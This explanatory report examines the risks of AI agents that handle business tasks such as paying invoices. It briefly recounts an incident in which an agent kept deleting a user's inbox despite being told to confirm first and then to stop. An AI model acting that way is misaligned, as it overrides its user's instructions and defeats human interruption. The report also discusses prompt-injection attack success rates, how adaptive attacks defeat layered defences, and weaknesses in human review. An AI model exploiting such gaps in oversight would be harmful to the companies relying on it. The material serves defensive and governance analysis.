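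An invoice agent has to read what suppliers send and reply to them, so it can't easily do without outside content or an outward channel. The manufacturer could limit the private data instead. While the agent handles the packaging supplier's invoice, the software could load only that supplier's orders, deliveries and correspondence. A successful attack would then reveal mostly what the supplier already knew, not its competitors' prices. An attacker could still divert a payment, because that takes only outside content and permission to pay.

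### Stolen credentials at Salesloft Drift

Attackers can also steal the credentials an agent's product uses, without manipulating the model. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, used OAuth tokens to connect to the Salesforce systems where many companies keep customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that attackers obtained these tokens and used them from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data.

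The attackers then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, which Google's analysts believe was their main aim. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August. Google later found that the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (The Hacker News, 2025), though not all of them necessarily lost data.

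CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* accurately linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent", but the phrase could suggest that the attackers manipulated a model. Larsen and colleagues describe no such manipulation. In their account, the attackers used stolen tokens to send ordinary database queries. The same theft would have been possible if Drift had been a calendar with no AI, and a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it.

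The theft was worse because one product, Drift, had standing access to so many companies' records. Access to fewer records would have limited the loss at each company. The Hacker News reports that the attackers also stole refresh tokens, which software uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Short-lived access tokens alone therefore might not have helped much.

### How often attacks succeed in tests

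In the Gray Swan competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents using software tools, 3.1% against those operating a computer screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. Most of the models also ran with their extended reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-exchange attacks, not as an estimate of how often companies suffer them. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

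A low rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability a, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

chance of a success = 1 − (1 − a)^n

If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, however. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's early 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be almost 100%, so attacks probably failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. Safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all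 200 attempts against the same model failed, so a buyer needs results for the kind of work the agent will do.

Newer models are much more resistant to such attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions earlier in the year. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own tests, the failure rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an eighteenfold improvement, compared with about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks. The two tests measure different things, but OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra against the kind of automated attacker used in its own tests, so the Gray Swan result is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

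The attack success rate against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 8.5%, but the difference does not establish which model is safer unless the attacks and safeguards were the same. When Opus 5 operated a web browser, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

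Companies that use older or cheaper models face a larger risk. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes the small model GPT-4o-mini, found that attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of undefended runs when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% under a simpler automatic check. Attacks also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed, from 77.5% in normal conditions to 62.6% when the material contained an attack.

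All these rates describe what happens once an attack arrives. If a company received 20 emails with hidden instructions in a year and each had a 2% chance of working, it should expect about one successful attack every two and a half years. The tests do not measure how many such emails companies receive, and that number would probably rise if the attacks became profitable.

### What defences cost in usefulness

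A defence can make an agent safer by making it useless, since an agent that can't complete any tasks can't complete an attacker's. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both safety and usefulness in *DefenseComposer*. They added combinations of 13 defences to an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested each combination on 40 normal tasks and 240 attacks in simulated banking, travel and office work.

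| Defences | Normal tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Two: marking the boundaries of content and restricting the available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Four: marking outside text, checking proposed actions and two ways of cleaning tool results | 5.0% | 0.0% |

With the pair of defences, the agent completed one fewer of the 40 tasks than it did undefended and used 40% less text, while successful attacks fell from 32 to one. All four defences together stopped the last attack too, but the agent completed only two tasks. Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of its 38 failures to the defences interfering with one another, for example when one removed information that another needed to approve an action. Repairing some of these conflicts raised completion to 35%.

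Those attacks were fixed in advance. When the researchers designed attacks with knowledge of the defences and their order, 8% succeeded against each of the two combinations. The extra defences therefore gave no visible benefit against an informed attacker, and the pair's 0.4% overstated its protection.

Other trade-offs between completing tasks and stopping attacks are less extreme. *CapLite* (2026) presents a defence for agents built on small language models and compares it with several others under attack. With a defence called Progent, agents completed 40.6% of their tasks, but 676 attacks succeeded. With CapLite, they completed 29.0%, and no attack succeeded. Progent might suit an agent that sorts newsletters. CapLite looks better for one that pays suppliers, because a successful attack would lose the company money, whereas a clerk could spend time finishing the tasks left undone.

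Models lack a separation between instructions and data, and some researchers have tried to add one. *Heads of Security* (2026) tests methods of this kind on an open model from OpenAI. With one of them, ASIDE, the model consistently failed to make tool calls and completed almost no tasks. With another defence, SecAlign, which relies on training, the model made a tool call in about 30% of its responses in one test, although the user had asked only for a summary of an email.

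Restricting tools works best when a company knows in advance what a task will need. *ActGuard* (2026) reports that tight restrictions can block legitimate steps when an agent must change its plan, and that filters may remove useful information along with the attack. An agent matching an invoice to an order needs the same few look-ups nearly every time, so strict limits rarely hinder it. But if it discovers that the warehouse has returned half the boxes, it may need a credit-note tool that the company has withheld, and the invoice then goes to the clerk.

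## When human review catches mistakes and when it does not

When a filter or a spending limit stops an agent, the decision usually passes to a person, and protection then depends on that person's judgement. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested that judgement in a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

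One group of 34 people, none of whom worked in software, had to allow or deny every action after reading a plain description of it. On average, they blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions. They spent 142 seconds on the whole day's decisions, or about eight seconds each.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted any action the tasks did not call for as overreach, including phoning the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed and many travellers would welcome. But 12 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. Nobody's real files or money were at stake, so people might be more careful at work, but they would also have far more than 18 decisions to make.

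### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's wrong advice, even when other information contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. For example, a clerk makes the first kind of error by paying an invoice for £12,400 because the system wrongly lists that as the agreed price, and the second kind by paying the same invoice twice because the system did not flag the duplicate.

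*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the three correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the wrong ones lowered scores by about 28 points on each case where they appeared.

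Experience reduces the effect of wrong AI suggestions on reviewers but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

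*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did realistic work. Many of the nine studies used paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both the general public and a sample from the US military academy at West Point rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Rejecting correct advice can also cause problems, such as when a clerk rejects valid payments and suppliers have to wait.

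There is less evidence from real workplaces. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. This finding does not show what physicians do when an assessment is wrong.

### Loss of situation awareness

Human review can also fail because the reviewer no longer knows enough about the work to step in, a problem called loss of situation awareness. If an agent has matched every invoice for a year and then breaks down, the clerk may not remember which suppliers bill in instalments or where the warehouse keeps its delivery records.

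Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared two or more degrees of automation, in fields such as aviation and process control. They ranked a system as more automated if it took over later stages of the four-stage model (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) or did more within a stage. They then calculated the correlation, from −1 to +1, between these rankings and people's results.

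| Outcome | Experiments | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and a person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people performed better and tended to find the work easier while the system worked, but they performed worse when it failed. This pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared support for analysis with support for decisions, where the correlation between automation and performance was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, so they lose this awareness when a machine chooses for them.

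An AI system that recommends paying £12,000 has already started to take over the decision, even if it has read-only access. So a company that never lets its AI make payments may still end up with clerks who can't do the job without it.

The correlations measure how consistently results moved in one direction, not how far. The −0.90 correlation comes from at most six experiments, and most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. The failures were complete breakdowns, whereas an agent that misreads an invoice keeps working and produces a plausible answer. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces.

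A newer experiment had a similar result. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people did a simulated air traffic control task. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, people who had used the less automated version resolved it faster than those who had used the more automated one.

### What reviewers need

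Reviewers need time and skill to catch mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 Python programmers a coding agent and six small tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The programmers found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 such defects with usable results. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

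The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is presumably the time it took to fix the defect, so spending five more minutes on the other tasks would not necessarily have helped. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, the programmers rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a company can't count on reviewers to ask for help when they need it.

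A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

Reviewers also need information that does not come from the agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an agent calculated how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. For six users, it could not find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of them noticed. The researchers later gave 12 other people an interface that highlighted the agent's evidence and assumptions. It made them more confident but hardly more accurate, and their confidence rose most when they accepted a wrong answer. The highlights were based on the agent's own account, so if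 the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface did too.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied a reviewer's access to the original sources. The reviewer, an AI model, checked drafts of company financial figures and caught none of the errors without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The percentages may not apply to people, but a clerk who reads only an agent's summary of an invoice also lacks the records needed to check it, in this case the order and the delivery record.

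A second opinion can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, again with deliberate errors in three of six recommendations. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw neither. *Trusting the Tool* describes another method, in which people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. A clerk could do this for one invoice in 20, which would also keep the clerk in practice.

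Finally, reviewers need the authority to refuse. The European Data Protection Supervisor advises that reviewers should be able to override a system without fear of repercussions, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025). Refusing must also be easy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. If a clerk can approve a payment with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the clerk will approve some wrong payments to avoid the form.

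### Fatigue over 10,000 invoices

Even a skilled reviewer with good information can lose concentration. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Over the same months, the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell.

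Reviewers may have approved more code because the agents improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, but they consider habit and a growing workload more likely causes, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. Better code would also attract fewer comments, however, so the decline in comments is consistent with either explanation.

Reviewer fatigue could double the loss in the earlier expected-loss example, in which an agent got 100 of 10,000 invoices wrong. A fresh reviewer who catches 70% of the errors misses 30, while a tired one who catches 40% misses 60. If a quarter of errors are irreversible, the loss rises from $16,125 to $32,250. The automated checks missed 40 errors, fewer than the tired reviewer, whose work would cost another $6,667.

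Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. At two minutes per invoice, this reviewer encounters an error about once every three hours and 20 minutes. If a better agent made only ten errors, the reviewer would encounter one about every 33 hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and argues that checking can become more expensive as AI becomes more accurate. The company would still be better off with the better agent, because even if the reviewer caught only 40% of its ten errors, six would get through instead of 30.

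A company can measure a reviewer's detection rate by planting known errors, such as 50 false invoices that the payment software will block even if the reviewer approves them. If the reviewer catches 20, the rate is about 40%.

### The Deloitte Australia report

AI that has no power to act can still cause harm when human reviewers miss its mistakes. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for A$440,000. The report assessed a welfare compliance system, including whether its software matched the law and official policy. Newsday (2025) reports that it contained a fabricated quote from a court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist. Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the corrected version deleted more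 than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

In a letter to the government on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) said its staff had used AI near the end of the work to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte said they had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, its chief executive apologised and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements can be true if staff read the output but skipped the check against the sources that their training required.

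A false reference looks just like a real one, so reviewers could find the problem only by looking up each source. Completing citations sounds like a minor task, which may be why nobody checked closely enough. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, told reporters that he had alerted the media. He knew the field and had no part in producing the report.

The AI only prepared text. People at Deloitte put it in the report, and the department put the report on its website. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract's original value. The department also had to replace the report and demand a full check of its references.

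### Four ways to organise review

A company can have a person approve every action, check a random sample, handle only the exceptions that software flags, or monitor the agent and interrupt it. The table applies each method to the same 10,000 invoices with 100 errors. All the inputs are invented, including the assumptions that a person takes two minutes per invoice and catches 70% of the errors in the invoices examined.

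| Method | Invoices a person examines | Time | Errors caught or prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every payment | 10,000 | 333 hours | 70, or 40 if the reviewer is tired |
| Check a random 5% | 500 | 17 hours | 3 or 4, often after payment |
| Handle exceptions | 500 | 17 hours | 42, if the flagged invoices contain 60 errors |
| Monitor and interrupt | None individually | Depends on the system | 80 if all the errors come in one run and the person stops it after 20; few or none if they are scattered |

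Approving every action gives a person the chance to stop any error before it takes effect, including errors nobody predicted. It makes most sense for a few large or irreversible actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details. When people get hundreds of requests, they stop reading them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents with agents and files. Users had switched to automatic approval in 80 of the 105, and the prompt did not make clear what the command would do in 31. Some reports fell into both groups.

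A random sample leaves time for a thorough check. A reviewer could spend 20 minutes on each of the 500 invoices and still need only half as long as it takes to approve all 10,000. Comparing many cases can also reveal problems that no single case shows. A reviewer who compares 500 decisions might notice that a system favours men, which may be impossible to tell from one application. In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations, and they followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. But if one payment in 10,000 would be disastrous, a 5% sample has only a 5% chance of including it, so sampling is suitable only where the company can recover from the errors that reviewers miss.

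Reviewing only the exceptions lets people focus on the cases most likely to be wrong. In the example, 12% of the flagged invoices contain an error, compared with 1% of all invoices. The higher error rate should also help the reviewer stay alert. This method misses errors that the software does not flag. Systems differ in how well they choose what to flag, even when they are about equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

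The best remedy is to add ordinary review of some cases the AI did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated review with and without this addition for errors in US food benefit payments. When the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases met the study's target in 21 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary review raised that number to 27, because people could find kinds of error that the AI could not.

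A correct flag also helps only if the user acts on it. In another group in Yan's experiment, a model passed only ten of the 18 actions to the user, including all seven that the user had not requested. Users still approved 46% of those seven, so having fewer decisions to make did not noticeably improve their judgement.

Monitoring lets one person oversee far more actions than they could approve individually. It works best when errors repeat, such as when an agent misreads every invoice in a new layout, and when actions are slow or easy to reverse. Experienced Claude Code users seem to work this way, approving fewer actions in advance and interrupting more often. But monitoring relies heavily on situation awareness, because the person must recognise a problem in work they are not doing and then take over.

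The agent also has to stop when a person interrupts it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to. Yan points out that once an agent has started acting, a person may step in too late.

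## Who is responsible for what an agent does

If an AI agent makes a wrong payment and nobody stops it in time, the company using the agent usually has to answer for the mistake first. The agent can't bear the loss, because it owns nothing and the law does not treat it as a person. It is less certain how much the company can recover from its software suppliers, and whether an outsider who is harmed has to prove that the company was careless.

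### Why software is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. A purchasing manager who orders boxes for a manufacturer is an agent. The order binds the manufacturer, but the manager owes the manufacturer duties, such as following its instructions, and may have to pay compensation for breaching them. Software can't agree to act for anyone or owe anyone a duty. The FCA's Mills Review cites the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, as saying that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them.

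Courts tend to treat what software does as an act of the company using it. That works well for debts and contracts but is harder to apply to accidents. If a clerk carelessly sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the employer is usually liable, however well it trained and supervised the clerk. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Software can't be careless in the legal sense, so there is no employee's fault for the company to answer for. A customer suing for negligence may have to show that the company itself was careless, for example in how it tested the agent or set its limits. A company with good controls might then avoid paying for a mistake that would have cost it money if a clerk had made it. Few courts have had to decide this question.

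### Contracts that no person has read

US law had a rule for contracts made by software long before language models existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) as a model law for states to adopt, and every state except New York has done so, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. This definition covers both simple ordering scripts and AI agents.

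Section 14 of the act contains three rules. The first allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", in the wording of Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*. The second allows a person to form a contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button that the person knows will complete a purchase. The third, which appears in Colorado's version (Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-71.3-114*), leaves the contract's terms to the ordinary law that applies to it.

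Suppose a US manufacturer's agent orders 20,000 boxes instead of 2,000, at $6.00 each, and the supplier's software accepts. The manufacturer can't escape the $120,000 contract merely because nobody saw the order. It would also have a weak argument that the order was not its own act. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own because they regard the software as a tool.

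Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the software gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and not have benefited from it. A shopper who typed 20,000 instead of 2,000 might qualify, but the manufacturer would not, because its own software made the mistake. It would have to rely on its contract or on the general law of mistake, under which a US buyer can sometimes get out of a contract if the seller had reason to know of the error.

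That test is hard to apply when the seller is also using software, because no person knew anything at the time. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after automated trades exchanged one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended when writing the trading program, and upheld the trades. It relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. A language model's developer does not write rules that fix the price of boxes, so examining what the developer knew and intended would reveal little about a particular order.

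### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can also be liable for a system that only answers questions. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto, later bought one back, and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

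The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that Air Canada had been negligent in giving it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another.

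Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Damages calculated from the ticket prices and charges listed in the decision come to C$670.88, which is C$20 more, because two of the tribunal's calculations are each off by C$10.

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada has little authority as a precedent. It comes from a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today points out, and courts don't have to follow it. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the tribunal decided the case without an oral hearing. Hedley (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024) calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially. Sookman (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024) sees it as a small step from earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools.

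The step may be even smaller than that, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been following a script. Air Canada also lost partly because it relied on its contract terms without providing a copy of them. The tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision does not settle whether a company that had tested its chatbot on thousands of questions could successfully argue that it had taken reasonable care, even if one customer got a wrong answer.

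### A refund that goes to the wrong account

Suppose the manufacturer owes a shop £12,000 for faulty goods, and its agent sends the refund to a stranger's account. The shop then pays its rent late and is charged £900. The manufacturer bought the agent from a software vendor, which built it on another company's AI model. The table shows roughly what each party could claim under English law.

| Claim | Contract | Negligence | Product liability |
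|---|---|---|---|
| Shop against manufacturer | £12,000 almost certainly, £900 perhaps | Adds little to the contract claim | Does not cover this loss |
| Manufacturer against vendor | Depends on what the vendor promised and on any cap | The contract usually caps this too | Does not cover this loss |
| Vendor against model developer | Depends on the developer's terms | The contract usually caps this too | Does not cover this loss |
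| Shop against vendor or developer | No contract between them | Unlikely to succeed | Does not cover this loss |

The shop has a strong claim because paying a stranger does not settle a debt. The manufacturer still owes the shop the £12,000, and the shop does not have to show how the mistake happened or whether AI was involved. The shop can recover the £900 only if the two companies could reasonably have foreseen that kind of loss when they made their contract. The manufacturer can demand its money back from the stranger, who may have spent it.

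The manufacturer will find it harder to recover from the vendor. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses. If the manufacturer pays £6,000 a year for the agent and has to compensate the shop for the late rent, it bears at least £6,900 of the £12,900, even if the vendor admits fault. An English court can refuse to apply an unreasonable cap in a vendor's standard terms, but it may hesitate when both sides are experienced businesses.

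The vendor may also deny fault and blame the manufacturer for giving the agent too much access, as Amazon blamed misconfigured permissions for its outage. The vendor could then make a similar claim against the model developer. But if the developer promised only to provide a working service and warned that its model makes mistakes, a single wrong account number may not breach their contract. AI developers often promise to protect business customers against copyright claims, but those promises don't cover a wrong payment.

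The shop has no contract with the vendor or the developer. English courts rarely award negligence damages for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant, and neither company had any dealings with the shop. If the manufacturer went bankrupt before paying, the shop could lose most of its money, even if the model was the cause.

Product liability rules make a producer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A fire in a customer's home caused by an agent that controlled the heating could qualify, but a misdirected refund would not. The UK's 1987 law has similar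 limits, and it is unclear whether it covers software supplied without a physical product.

### What insurers cover

In 2026, some insurers began to exclude AI from standard policies. In January, Verisk, whose policy wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. These apply to general liability policies, which rarely cover misdirected payments. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Such an exclusion would apply in much the same way whether the AI made a payment or only recommended it.

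Crime insurance typically covers theft and fraud, so an agent's own mistake may not qualify. A prompt injection attack is closer to fraud, but some policies pay only if a criminal deceives an employee, and an insurer could argue that software is not an employee. A company that relies on such a policy should ask the insurer to state in writing whether it covers deception of an AI agent.

Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched specialist insurance in 2025 for AI systems that perform worse than expected. It could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example. It might not pay for a single wrong refund, however large, if the agent still met its expected accuracy. The FCA's Mills Review describes AI insurance products as still emerging.

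### Rules on automated decisions

The European rules that most directly restrict automation depend on what a system decides or what companies use it for, and little on whether it can change a record or move money.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents or the decision is necessary for a contract with them. In both cases, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

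An agent that rejects a loan application by itself could fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. One that pays a packaging company £12,000 normally would not, because the decision is about a company rather than an individual. A system that only produces a score may also fall under it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. A company therefore can't avoid the article just by having a clerk click to confirm every score. The UK has replaced Article 22 with looser rules in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, although people can still contest significant automated decisions and ask for human intervention.

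The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every action.

High-risk uses under the EU AI Act include employment and credit assessment, so a read-only system that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while an agent that pays suppliers generally is not. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, shows that it can also apply to companies outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. A British manufacturer that uses AI to hire for a factory in Poland could therefore have to comply.

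These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and to national arrangements for checking compliance. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The stand-alone group includes systems used in employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review, which also warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause in AI regulation. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, already applies to many of the same decisions.

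The amendment also weakened a duty that covers all kinds of AI systems. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development.

### Personal accountability in UK finance

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can hold individual managers responsible as well as companies. Under the Senior Managers Regime, companies assign each important area of the business to a named person, who must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules. The FCA's Mills Review examines how well this works as AI becomes more autonomous, using the same five human roles as Feng and colleagues.

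The review finds that the regime works well while a person operates the AI, collaborates with it or decides on its recommendations. Applying the regime becomes more complicated when the AI prepares actions for a person to approve. The first serious difficulty arises when the AI acts within set limits and people only observe. The named manager is still accountable, but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control, especially if an outside supplier has changed the model since the company tested it.

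No company that responded to the review argued for changing this model of accountability. Many wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps, and the review recommends that the FCA clarify how the regime applies. It also recommends a framework for identifying agents, checking their authority and allocating liability, preferably developed as part of Open Finance, a programme for sharing customers' financial data. However, it says companies may adopt agents before the Open Finance standards are ready. These recommendations are addressed to the FCA's board and are not rules.

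In November 2026, the FCA set out its expectations for financial companies, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the regulator's main concern is agents that go beyond providing information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Companies must work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's reminder that obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

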